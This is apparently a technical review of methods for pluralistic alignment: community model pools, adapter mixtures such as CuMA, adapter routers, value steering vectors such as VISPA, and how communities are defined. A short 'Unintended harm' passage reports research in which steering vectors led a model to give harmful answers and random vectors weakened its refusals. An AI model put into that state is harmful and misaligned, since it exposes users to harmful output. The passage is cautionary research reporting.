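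### The aggregator's reading costs more than the comments

*Modular Pluralism* gives a much lower estimate of the computation the pool adds. Feng and colleagues compare the six community models, which have 7 billion weights each, to an aggregator with 405 billion, the size they assume for GPT-4. Since 6 × 7 / 405 is 0.104, they conclude that the pool adds 10.4% to the computation, or 1.7% if the system calls only one community model.

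This estimate depends on the aggregator being very large. With LLaMA2-13B, one of the models they tested, the same formula gives a 323% increase. Many recent large models also use only some of their weights for each token. If an aggregator used 40 billion weights per token, the six community models would roughly double the computation.

The formula also leaves out the comments that the aggregator has to read. The computation for a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights it passes through, so we can estimate the total by multiplying weights by tokens. Take a 50-token question and 300-token comments and answers, with the weights in billions:

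- Large model answering alone: 405 × 350 = 141,750
- Six community models writing comments: 6 × 7 × 350 = 14,700
- Large model reading the comments: 405 × 1,800 = 729,000

Writing the comments adds 10.4% to the computation needed for a plain answer, but having the aggregator read them adds about 514%, so the pool needs more than six times as much computation in total. The bill would probably rise by less, because hardware processes input faster than it generates output and providers usually charge less for input. Still, an operator with a large aggregator would save far more by asking for 100-token comments than by replacing the community models with smaller ones.

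The 1.7% figure also doesn't fit the steerable mode, to which Feng and colleagues apply it, because in the method they describe, all six models write comments before the aggregator selects one. Only their routed baseline, which chooses a community first, calls just one of them. In the example above, that baseline would need about 1.9 times the computation of a plain answer, mostly because the large model still has to read one comment.

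### What an adapter saves

The community models in *Modular Pluralism* are already low-rank adapters, so the pool already has the largest saving in memory. An adapter adds a correction BA to a weight matrix W, so an input x produces Wx + BAx. The rank is the width of the narrow matrix B. An adapter of rank 16 stores very little, but it can change the output along at most 16 independent directions.

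Mistral-7B has about 7.24 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, one copy takes 14.5 GB and six full copies take 87 GB. Suppose instead that six communities share one copy, and each has a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices. (These are two of the matrices that determine how the model uses the earlier words in a text.) The query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the value matrix is 4,096 by 1,024, in each of 32 layers. One adapter therefore has

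32 × 16 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 4,096 + 1,024) ≈ 6.8 million numbers

A rank-16 adapter takes 13.6 MB, so six need about 82 MB beyond the shared model. Rank 16 is only an example, since Feng and colleagues report using default settings without giving the rank. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for Llama 2 7B and gets 6.3 MB for a rank-6 adapter. At rank 16, adapters for a hundred communities would add less than 1.4 GB, so memory is rarely a good reason to leave a community out of a pool.

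Adapters do little to reduce the computation needed to write the comments. Each token still passes through all 7.24 billion shared weights, and the adapter adds about 0.1% more. An operator can avoid this addition by adding BA to W in advance, but then each community needs a full copy of the model again. Keeping the adapters separate and running the six comments as one batch is better, because the hardware then loads the shared weights only once per step for all six. Each comment also needs working memory for the tokens already processed. Six comments of 350 tokens each, including the question, need about 275 MB, more than three times the size of the adapters.

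Training also takes little compute, as it did for Taubenfeld and colleagues' Republican adapter. Most of the remaining compute goes to generating the comments and having the aggregator read them.

### One answer from a mixture of adapters

CuMA, the system that Sun and colleagues built, avoids both costs by using adapters without separate comments. It has one base model and eight adapters, and a small network called a router picks two of the adapters for each token. The router receives the model's internal representation of the text and a numerical summary of the user's profile, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". It scores the eight adapters, keeps the top two and turns their scores into weights that add up to 1. If the two scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is

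Wx + 0.73 B₁A₁x + 0.27 B₂A₂x

The result is a single answer suited to one kind of user, which makes CuMA a method for steerable pluralism.

No adapter belongs to a named community. During training, the router learns how to divide work among the adapters, with a penalty for leaving some unused. Countries with similar routing patterns also tended to be neighbours on a well-known map of cultural values. When different groups asked the same question, the adapters used overlapped by 76.4% on maths problems but only 18.2% on value questions. That division is sensible, but unlike with the pool, a community has no adapter of its own to inspect or replace, and the operator can't add a community by adding an adapter.

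Sun and colleagues designed CuMA to prevent what they call mean collapse. They argue that when one set of weights learns from groups with conflicting values, the groups' training signals interfere, and the model settles on an average that represents nobody. Their proof treats the model's answers as a single bell curve. Suppose two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 10, one centred on 2 and the other on 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. The single bell curve that fits both best has

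centre = ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5
variance = 1 + 3² = 10

The curve peaks at 5, where ratings are about 2% as common as at 2 or 8. Its standard deviation is 3.2, so it is much wider than either group's curve.

The mathematics is correct, but its assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. Unlike a single bell curve, which has only one peak, a language model can give two survey options 50% each. It can also learn to vary its answers with the person described in the prompt, and the study's prompts include that person's profile. Experiments are needed to determine whether one set of weights fails at this.

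### How well the adapter mixture predicts answers

The main test used 500,000 answers from the World Values Survey, covering 65 countries. The model had to predict a person's answer to a question from their profile. Sun and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the model's answers and that of people's actual answers. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

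| Method | Share of weights trained | Accuracy | Distance, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0% | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Persona prompt | 0% | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| One rank-64 adapter | 0.37% | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| All weights retrained | 100% | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA, routed by text only | 2.31% | 45.4% | 0.279 |
| CuMA, eight rank-8 adapters | 1.53% | 49.0% | 0.198 |
| CuMA, eight rank-64 adapters | 4.15% | 50.6% | 0.188 |

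Eight rank-8 adapters have as many parameters in total as one rank-64 adapter, so CuMA's nine-point lead in that comparison comes from the routing, the router's own weights, or a difference in training, rather than from larger adapters.

A difference in training is quite possible. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ for Qwen3-8B and 5×10⁻⁶ for Llama 3.1 8B, both low for adapters. If the single adapter used the same rates, it may not have learned enough. With Llama it reached 34.3%, below the 37.1% that a persona prompt reached without training. The results also seem to contain a copying error. On a second dataset, the single adapter has the same two scores, 38.53 and 30.50, for both base models, and so does another baseline.

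Part of the gain comes from giving the router a profile of the person asking. When Sun and colleagues removed the profile from the router, accuracy fell by 3.6 points to 47.1%, and the distance rose only slightly, from 0.188 to 0.197. This version still beat every other method in the table. Its prompt probably still contained the profile, so the router could have picked up some of the same information from the text.

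On profiles that weren't in the training data, CuMA's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.1%, while HydraLoRA's fell from 45.4% to 36.2%. But these profiles were new combinations of attributes such as age, gender and education, within countries that the training data already covered. A 60-year-old Kenyan man with a degree could count as a new profile even if the training data included thousands of other Kenyans. The test therefore doesn't show that CuMA can represent a country or community it has no data on.

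For written answers, GPT-4o judged CuMA's reply better suited to the user than the base model's in 77–78% of cases on two datasets. GPT-4o had also supplied the rewards for training this version, which could have inflated the result, but a version trained only on people's recorded preferences did nearly as well, at 75–78%. Five researchers who checked 100 of the answers preferred CuMA's in 74% of cases, but they compared the answers with published cultural profiles instead of asking people from those cultures.

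These results are some of the more direct evidence that training represents a group better than a persona prompt does. But the training used answers to the same survey, which are far more specific than the news articles and forum posts used to train the community models in *Modular Pluralism*. Sun and colleagues didn't compare CuMA with a pool.

They did measure what routing costs, for Qwen3-8B with one request at a time on one graphics card.

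| | One adapter | CuMA, eight rank-8 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 15.4 GB | 16.2 GB |
| Time to first token | 45.5 ms | 124.5 ms |
| Tokens per second | 44.2 | 34.8 |

A 300-token answer would take about 8.7 seconds with CuMA, 28% longer than the 6.8 seconds with one adapter. That increase is modest for a system that replaces six comments and a summary with a single answer. Sun and colleagues didn't report response times for the larger version with the best scores, and times could differ for a service that handles many requests at once.

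### Routers built for tasks

Other researchers have built routers for large collections of adapters that others have trained. These routers need no training, so an operator can add an adapter without rebuilding the system. They would suit a pool of community models if they could recognise a viewpoint, but their developers tested them on tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and maths.

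*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes LORAUTER, a system that starts with a list of tasks and up to 200 solved examples of each. It tries the adapters on the examples and records which one does best on each task. When a query arrives, the system compares its text with the examples, finds the three most similar tasks and combines their adapters. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the adapters get weights of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

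Dhasade and colleagues tested LORAUTER, a router that combines three adapters, on 48 tasks with Llama 2 7B. They scored it as a percentage of the performance of the adapter trained for each task. LORAUTER scored 101.2% when that adapter was available and 88.4% when they removed both the adapter and the task's examples. Choosing only one adapter lowered these scores to 99.0% and 81.8%, a larger drop when the task's own adapter was missing. With 1,567 adapters that other people had published online, LORAUTER scored 85.7% on unfamiliar tasks.

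LoRAWeaver, a system from D Souza and colleagues, chooses adapters by how they change the model's internal representation of a query. For each adapter, it stores the average direction of that change over 20 training examples. It then runs the new query through every adapter and, separately in each layer, favors those that push it in nearly the same direction as their stored average. With Llama 2 7B, it averaged 50.2 points on the same kind of test when the right adapter was available and 47.7 when it wasn't. Always using the right adapter scored 58.2. Comparing queries before they had passed through the adapters scored 44.5 with the right adapter available and 39.5 without it.

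LoRAWeaver took about 0.29 seconds to try 48 adapters on one graphics card, regardless of the answer's length. Trying six would take less than 0.04 seconds. Choosing an adapter therefore takes little time, and the larger risk is choosing the wrong one.

### Can a router recognise a viewpoint?

Matching questions to adapters by task or topic probably can't separate viewpoints on the same topic. Suppose one adapter is trained on conservative newspapers and another on a left-leaning forum, and both sources discuss immigration at length. The question "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" is about equally similar to both. LORAUTER is also harder to apply here because it finds the best adapter by checking answers against a correct one. An operator could use Republicans' survey answers as the correct ones for a "Republican" task, but the router would still receive the same question text for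 every group.

LoRAWeaver seems more promising because two adapters with opposing outlooks might push the same question in different directions. But it checks whether a query resembles an adapter's training examples, and a neutrally worded question may resemble both adapters' examples equally. If a user writes about "illegals" instead of "undocumented workers", the router might choose the adapter whose training text uses that word, and so tend to give users the outlook their wording already suggests. Nobody appears to have tested either system on viewpoints, so these are predictions.

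Combining adapters with opposing views may also make them partly cancel out, as two groups' opinions do in an average. Adapters for related tasks can complement one another, which is why LORAUTER does better with three than with one. Sun and colleagues found some evidence of cancelling in CuMA. When they combined all eight adapters instead of the top two, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.1% and the distance from people's answers rose from 0.188 to 0.227. With LoRAWeaver, each layer could also use a different community's adapter, so nobody could say whose view the answer expressed.

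The routed baseline in *Modular Pluralism* is the closest thing to a test of routing among viewpoints. With ChatGPT, it usually did worse than using no community model.

### One community or all of them

How much a system loses by consulting only one community depends on what the user wants. One suitable community model is enough to answer how a trade unionist would see a policy, so the other five comments are unnecessary. But a user who wants the range of reasonable answers needs more than one community, however well the router chooses.

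For distributional pluralism, a system can use less compute, without a sophisticated router, by drawing one community's model at random for each reply. In the earlier example, the population-weighted mixture of communities A, B and C was 0.59. If the system draws A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the average over many replies is still 0.59, with about a third of the compute needed to consult all three each time. This works for a simulated survey with thousands of answers, but it doesn't help someone who asks once, because that person sees only one community's view.

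Routing by the user's profile requires information the system may not have. CuMA's profiles can include age, gender, country, education, marital status, religion, ethnicity and employment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these details may be missing, wrong or unavailable for privacy reasons, and suggest inferring them as future work. They didn't test what happens when the profile is wrong. A system that guessed a user's religion from their name, for instance, could answer from the wrong outlook without the user knowing why.

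Even a correct profile is a weak predictor of an individual's views. With the full profile, CuMA predicted only about half of people's survey answers correctly. A devout 60-year-old may hold unusually liberal views on immigration, but routing by profile would give that user an answer more typical of devout 60-year-olds. Users may also want to know what other people think. For example, a tenant preparing for a public meeting would learn more from the farmer's view than from another tenant's.

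A system could let users choose whose view to hear instead of guessing. This needs no personal data and hardly any computation, but the system would have to list the available communities, since users can only choose ones they know about.

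## Can steering vectors replace community models?

An adapter takes little storage, but it still needs a body of text from its community and a training run. A steering vector needs only pairs of short texts that differ in one value. It is also about a hundred times smaller than the adapters in the previous section's example.

### From text pairs to a direction

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, so adding some of that direction tends to make the text express more of the concept. If h is the list for one token at one layer and v is the steering vector, the model continues from

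h′ = h + λv

where λ is the strength of the push. The weights don't change, and setting λ to 0 restores the original model.

To make a vector for tradition, a developer collects pairs of texts that describe the same situation but differ in that value. For example, a family might keep its old funeral customs in one text because they tie the generations together, and drop them in the other because they take too long. The model reads both texts, and the developer subtracts the second text's activations from the first's. Since both texts are about funerals, that topic mostly cancels out, and the difference should mainly reflect tradition. The developer can use the average difference over many pairs as v, or instead use the main axis along which the differences vary. A third option is to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability that the activations express tradition, and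 use the direction in which this probability rises fastest.

If λ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text falls apart. A developer can fix λ at a value such as 0.5 or 1, or use the probe to set it for each question. Suppose the probe gives the activations a score s, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the probe's own weights have length L. The smallest push that reaches a target score t is then

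λ = (t − s) / L

For a target probability of 90%, t is 2.2. If s is −0.8, which corresponds to 31%, and L is 2, then λ is 1.5. If the activations already score above the target, λ is 0.

### Thirty-one values, six comments

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong et al., 2026) replaces the six community models with steering vectors for 31 values. Ten of these, such as tradition, security and benevolence, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Six are dimensions on which national cultures differ, such as individualism. Seven are moral theories and traditions, including utilitarianism, Ubuntu and Confucianism. Four come from AI safety (fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness), and the last four (face, karma, honour and spirituality) are meant to broaden the list beyond Western values.

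An entailment model scores how relevant each value is to a question and keeps the top six. For a test question about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, the system chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The reference list also included environmental protection and property rights, which none of the six directly addresses.

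LLaMA3-8B then writes six comments, each with one value's vector added at layers 10 to 25. Each comment gets only one vector because conflicting vectors can weaken one another and make the text unstable. Finally, an aggregator combines the comments in the same three ways as in the original pool. The operator needs access to the weights of the model that writes the comments, but the aggregator can be a closed model.

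A value can have a vector in the system and still rarely be chosen. On the coverage questions, harmfulness was among the six chosen 66% of the time and commonsense morality 53%. Confucianism appeared 22% of the time and karma 15%, but Ubuntu and face each less than 1%. Toxicity appeared 25% of the time, although hardly anyone would want it represented. In an example about eating a mango with dirty hands, the toxicity comment is described as exaggerated praise that ignores the health risk.

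The vectors save memory but not much computation. One value's vector has 4,096 numbers for each of 16 layers, which takes up 131 kB at 16 bits per number. But the system still has to generate six comments, and the aggregator has to process them all. On an older graphics card, LLaMA3-8B took 6.6 seconds per question to choose the values and then 46 seconds to generate the comments.

### Better coverage on health questions

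The table shows VISPA's coverage on the VITAL health questions, alongside earlier results for the community pool, a single prompted model, and EthosAgents, which writes new personas for each question.

| Main model | Prompted | Pool | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
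| LLaMA3-8B | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA covered more values than the pool with every main model, and fewer than EthosAgents only with the two Qwen2.5 models. The loss with the 14B model is doubtful, because EthosAgents' score there is uncertain. VISPA also did better than the prompted model in all seven rows, which neither the pool nor EthosAgents did, though in five rows its lead was only 2 to 3.3 points.

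That small lead may not be real. Zheng and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from earlier studies, which used an entailment classifier built for fact-checking. They name the same classifier in their text, but their list of models has a different one for the coverage test. If they scored VISPA with a different classifier, its scores aren't comparable with the others. In *Modular Pluralism*, using a different classifier nearly doubled the pool's coverage score.

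Results for two newer main models are more reliable, because earlier studies hadn't tested these models and the baselines had to be run again. With Gemma-3-12B, VISPA covered 37.8% of the values, EthosAgents 35.6%, the plain model 32.4% and the pool 19.7%. With Qwen3-8B, VISPA covered 38.2%, EthosAgents 32.4%, the plain model 23.0% and the pool 25.6%. VISPA therefore seems to cover more values than the pool, but neither test included a prompted model.

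On the general questions from *Modular Pluralism*, with LLaMA2-13B as the main model, VISPA covered 30.3% of the values, only about the same as role prompting with EthosAgents (30.0%).

### What the vectors contribute

To check that the vectors carry meaning, Zheng and colleagues replaced them with random directions, and average coverage over five main models fell from 35.3% to 19.9%. But random directions might lower coverage by damaging the comments. A better control would be six comments from the same model, either without steering or with a prompt that names the value. The comparisons include neither, so we can't tell how much of the coverage comes from the vectors and how much from six extra drafts, which was also the problem with the original pool.

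Choosing relevant values improved coverage only slightly. Across six main models, coverage averaged 36.7% with the chosen values, 34.7% with six random values from the list, and 36.3% with the ten Schwartz values used every time.

The method for finding the steering direction makes a larger difference. VISPA normally uses the probe, but the main-axis method raised coverage to 44.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.8% for Qwen2.5-14B, which closes the gap with EthosAgents. The main-axis method produced more gibberish (6.8% of comments, compared with 0.7% for the probe) but had a lower repetition rate (0.3%, compared with 17.3%).

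When models judged how a named value bears on a health situation, the wording of the prompt seemed to matter more than the vectors. With the ten Schwartz values and the original multiple-choice prompt for the comments, VISPA averaged 45.6% accuracy across seven main models, barely above the pool's 44.1%. An open-ended prompt raised VISPA's average to 52.9%, but the plain models averaged 53.5% without any comments.

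### A distance that doesn't match

Zheng and colleagues report that, with LLaMA2-13B, the Jensen–Shannon distance from a population's answers is 0.25 for VISPA, 0.38 for EthosAgents and 0.56 for the pool. The size of the improvement over the pool is uncertain because *Modular Pluralism* reports much lower distances for the pool, about 0.22 on MoralChoice and 0.30 on GlobalOpinionQA. Those two figures come from the table that seems to list the 7B model's results under the 13B model, but the main results give 0.286 for the 13B model on GlobalOpinionQA, which is still only about half of 0.56.

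The 0.56 first appeared in a test by Zhong and colleagues, who reran the pool on the first 1,000 cases. Zheng and colleagues say they reran the baselines themselves, but all six of their baseline figures match the earlier ones to two decimal places.

Zhong and colleagues call the measure a divergence, which is the square of the distance, but this difference can't explain the gap because a divergence of 0.56 would mean a distance of 0.75. Changing the base of the logarithm from e to 2 would raise 0.30 only to 0.36. The choice of cases could matter, but with the same main model, the pool scored 0.254 for moral scenarios and 0.305 for global surveys on VITAL's health questions.

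The discrepancy may come from a rerun that recorded only the chosen option, not its probability. With base-2 logarithms, a completely certain model scores 0.56 against an even split, so such a rerun would score 0.56 on every MoralChoice dilemma. But there are only 680 dilemmas, too few to fill 1,000 cases, so the match may be a coincidence, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. If the original figures are right, VISPA is about level with the pool on this test.

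The health results fit that more modest reading, at least for ChatGPT, where VISPA and the pool scored nearly the same on moral scenarios (0.213 and 0.214) and global surveys (0.271 and 0.274). With LLaMA2-7B, however, VISPA reduced the distance on the surveys from the pool's 0.395 to 0.195.

### Why pushing one value moves others

If a user asks whether to invest in nuclear energy and the operator adds a vector for social justice, the answer may also include more about costs and future generations, because the vectors for these concerns point in similar directions. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) call this spillover in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They made vectors for four concerns in climate debates: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics. With three common methods, the cosine similarity between vectors was 0.70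 to 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

The correction starts from a matrix G, which lists the overlap between every pair of vectors. The user's preferences form a list w, with one number per value. Ordinary steering uses these numbers directly as strengths, so the activations move by Gw along the vectors' directions. Pan and colleagues use the strengths

α = G⁻¹w

so the movement is GG⁻¹w, which is just w.

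If two values have an overlap of 0.7 and a user wants only the first, w is (1, 0). Ordinary steering moves the activations by 1 along the first direction and 0.7 along the second. The correction changes the strengths to about 1.96 and −1.37, subtracting some of the second vector to cancel the unwanted movement. The activations then move by 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1 along the first direction and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0 along the second. The combined steering vector is 1.4 times as long as in ordinary steering, and with an overlap of 0.95 it would be 3.2 times as long, so the correction becomes risky for values that have nearly the same vector. Pan and colleagues also describe a softer version for such cases.

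They tested the correction on 200 climate questions with the small Llama-3.2-3B model. Judges compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the one that emphasized a given value more. The net effect is the steered answers' win rate on the intended value minus their average win rate on the other three values.

| Vectors from average differences | Wins on intended value | Wins on other values | Net effect |
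|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Corrected steering | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the other values, which the corrected answers emphasised less than unsteered answers did. The intended value gained only 1.6 points. Chance is 50%, so even the corrected vector affected the intended value in fairly few answers. The cancellation is exact where the system adds the vectors, but later layers can mix the concepts again.

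VISPA steers one value per comment, but even a single vector affects other values too, so its six comments may differ less than their labels suggest. No published test seems to have added the correction to VISPA.

### Some spillover belongs to the value

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. A person who cares more about tradition will probably also care more about conformity, so a good steering vector for tradition should raise conformity a little.

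In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors follow this circle. They made vectors for 20 values from about 26,000 examples, then compared the similarity of each pair of vectors with the angle between the two values in the theory. On the Qwen3.5-9B base model, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.51, and simply averaging differences reached 0.46. Methods that learn a vector by optimising the model's output reached at most 0.12, even though they steered the output about as well. With the methods that had higher correlations, steering toward one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

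The circle accounts for part of the overlap between vectors, but far from all of it. After instruction tuning, the best correlation fell to 0.33, and the correlation for simple averaging fell to 0.24. VISPA steers instruction-tuned models, so its vectors may follow the theory less closely than base models' vectors would.

A system that removes all spillover could therefore simulate a person who reveres tradition but is indifferent to the values near it on the circle. Pan and colleagues' method can avoid this, because the user can give related values positive weights too. But someone then has to know which values go together for the people being represented. A religious order might combine strict tradition with care for strangers, even though these values are far apart on the circle.

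### Steering compared with adapters

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compares steering vectors with adapters for giving advice that suits one person's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh surveyed 959 Americans with a standard questionnaire on 19 Schwartz values and chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. They also used a language model to help write 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict.

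For each scenario, a classifier rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the person's score for that value, which measures how much they care about it relative to their own average. Suppose someone scores 1.2 on security, 0.4 on benevolence and −0.5 on achievement, and the relevance ratings are 0.5, 1 and 1. The products are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5, so the system targets security and benevolence and adds to the prompt that achievement matters less to this person.

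A prompt naming the two target values worked better than one describing the whole value profile or one giving the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Adding steering vectors to this prompt improved the results, and adding adapters instead gave the best results overall. The vectors and adapters came from the same contrasting examples, so the comparison between them is fairly direct. The weak result for the demographic prompt is less informative, because the test measured how well answers matched the value profile, which that prompt didn't contain.

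The system used only two vectors at a time because more would dilute each other and make incoherent answers more likely. Some people also benefited less because self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer toward. A pool built from vectors might therefore represent ambitious people less faithfully than generous ones.

### Unintended harm

A vector can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with its label. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made vectors from models they had trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples. When they added one of these vectors to an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B, the model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, most of them unrelated to the training examples. Without the vector, it almost never did. Harmful answers became more common as the vector's strength increased,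 then less common once the text began to become incoherent.

Value vectors come from different material, so this is only indirect evidence about them. Cao and colleagues cite more relevant earlier work, in which even random vectors made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. An operator who adds vectors for tradition or honour should therefore check that the model still refuses the harmful requests it refused before. VISPA's main benchmarks measure pluralism, so a system could do well on them while becoming less safe.

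### A value is not a community

A vector for tradition represents a value that designers chose and defined. In VISPA, a language model wrote both texts in each contrasting pair, so the vector reflects how that model portrays tradition. A community model instead learns from what its members wrote, whether or not anyone has named their values.

Suppose a village parish is divided over whether to house asylum seekers. Some parishioners appeal to the church's tradition of hospitality, and others want to keep the village as it was. A model trained on the parish's newsletters could learn both arguments, along with local details the newsletters might contain, such as the number of empty rooms in the old rectory and the words parishioners use for the newcomers. A steering vector for tradition contains no local facts and pushes every comment in the same direction, so the comments don't reflect the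 dispute within the parish.

People with different values can also agree, and some disagreements are about facts, even among people who share values. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, comments steered toward security, benevolence, commonsense morality, achievement, conformity and universalism all support wearing a mask to protect others from a virus. Many people who refuse masks doubt that masks work or distrust the officials who recommend them, so adding a comment steered toward a seventh value wouldn't necessarily represent their view.

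This compares steering vectors with what community models could do. The lightly trained community models in *Modular Pluralism* may not capture much of a community's facts or disputes either.

Values are enough for some uses. Someone making a medical decision may want to know which considerations are relevant, and someone seeking advice may want it to reflect their own priorities. The coverage test also suits a system built on values, because the test's reference lists consist of values, rights and duties.

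Vectors are less suitable when a user asks how a particular group sees an issue. On VITAL's questions about American groups, VISPA averaged 50.1% accuracy across the seven main models, compared with 46.1% for the pool and 53.8% for the plain models, so neither kind of comment improved average accuracy.

Estimating how many people hold each opinion is harder still. VISPA picks six values by their relevance to the question and gives them equal weight, regardless of how many people hold each one. An operator could weight the values with survey data, but would also need to know how each value translates into opinions in that population. Surveying the opinions directly would usually be easier.

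The difference matters most when an official wants to know whom a policy would harm. A vector for benevolence can produce a comment sympathetic to asylum seekers, but it can't supply the fact that one of them has waited two years for a decision and isn't allowed to work.

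## What counts as a community, and does its text represent it?

A community model can reflect the asylum seeker's two-year wait only if someone wrote about it and the developer assigned that text to a community. Developers usually assign text by a label it already has, such as the newspaper or forum that published it. Any such label wrongly includes or excludes some people.

| Boundary | Who may be wrongly included | Who may be left out |
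|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of a news source | Readers who buy the paper for its sport, and journalists who disagree with their readers | People who follow little news or read papers from both sides |
| Membership of an online forum | Visitors who post there to argue with the members | Members who read but don't post |
| Nationality or continent | Tourists and foreign residents who write about the country | People who write in a language the developer didn't collect |
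| Demographic group | People who fit the description but don't share the outlook | People for whom the survey has no category |
| Shared values | People who hold the value but apply it differently | People who reach the same opinion for other reasons |
| Self-identification | People who claim a label without much connection to the group | People who fit the label but reject or hide it |

Two studies provide some evidence on the size of these errors. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on American news, television and radio with national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The models better predicted the answers of people who follow the media closely, so a boundary based on news sources works less well for people who don't. Self-identification is also imperfect. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*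 (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025), 337 recruits said they were active in one of the listed political forums on Reddit, but 47 of them failed a short quiz about what people post there.

### Partisan models checked against a survey

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether a community's text represents its members' opinions. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They then compared the two models with an ANES survey of 3,080 Americans from April 2020.

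Twitter doesn't record its users' party, so Jiang and colleagues inferred it from the politicians each user followed. A user who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones counted as a Democrat. The threshold for Republicans was two, which kept the ratio of Democrats to Republicans close to what pollsters had found on Twitter. The rule assigned only 254,974 of 1,074,650 active users (24%) to a party. It left out anyone who followed politicians from both parties, and any Democrat who followed fewer than six. It could also count a reporter who followed Republicans for work as a Republican.

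The survey asked people to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each of these 30 items, each model completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored every completion as negative, neutral or positive. The party whose model had the higher average score was predicted to feel warmer toward the item. Over five runs, the predictions were right 97.3% of the time, or for about 29 of the 30 items.

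That score is high, but the test was easy, since answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70%. Searching the tweets for each surname and averaging their sentiment got 28 of the 30 items right, so training a model gained only about one item over a keyword search. GPT-3 also got 28 right when prompted to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. Jiang and colleagues chose the best of four prompts using the same 30 items on which they report results, and the trained models scored only 84.7% when the prompt was the bare name. About two-thirds of the completions also appeared word for word in the training tweets, so the models were partly retrieving existing text.

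The test also ignores how warmly each party felt about a figure, and the warmth in the tweets sometimes differed greatly from the survey. In the keyword search, Democrats' tweets were warmer toward Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, than toward any of the other 15 figures, but Democrats in the survey ranked him 11th. He also scored highly in both trained models, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to who uses Twitter. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next word was "liar", although "hero" was nearly as likely. But Republicans in the survey gave Anthony Fauci, a government adviser on the pandemic, 58 out of 100, more than any other figure except Donald Trump and Mike Pence.

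Another result supports keeping communities separate. When Jiang and colleagues trained a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and told it which party to represent, it got between 38% and 55% of the items right, a lower share than GPT-2 without the extra training. The tweets had no party labels, so the model could not learn which opinions went with which party.

### Checks since 2022

Later work has mostly used weaker standards than a survey of the community. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024), GPT-4o writes both the questions and the answers attributed to each online community. These answers serve as "semi-ground truths" because surveying real members is expensive, so a community model can score well by agreeing with GPT-4o. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) compares community models' output with real posts for meaning, emotion and toxicity.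 For almost all communities, training a model brought its output closer to the posts than giving it examples in a prompt. This shows only that the models write like the people who post.

Matching survey results isn't a complete test either. *MindVote* (2025) uses polls from social media instead and reports that models trained on traditional surveys have trouble with these polls. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) still presents CommunityLM as a way to measure partisan outlooks and proposes building similar models for states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts. Nobody appears to have trained a recent model on a community's text and compared its answers with a private survey of that community's members, though such a study would be easy to miss.

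### What can one model for Africa represent?

The political pool in *Modular Pluralism* improved the match to Nigerian survey answers much less than to American ones, so Feng and colleagues tried community models for other parts of the world. They took a collection of texts about cultures, split it by continent, and trained one model on each part.

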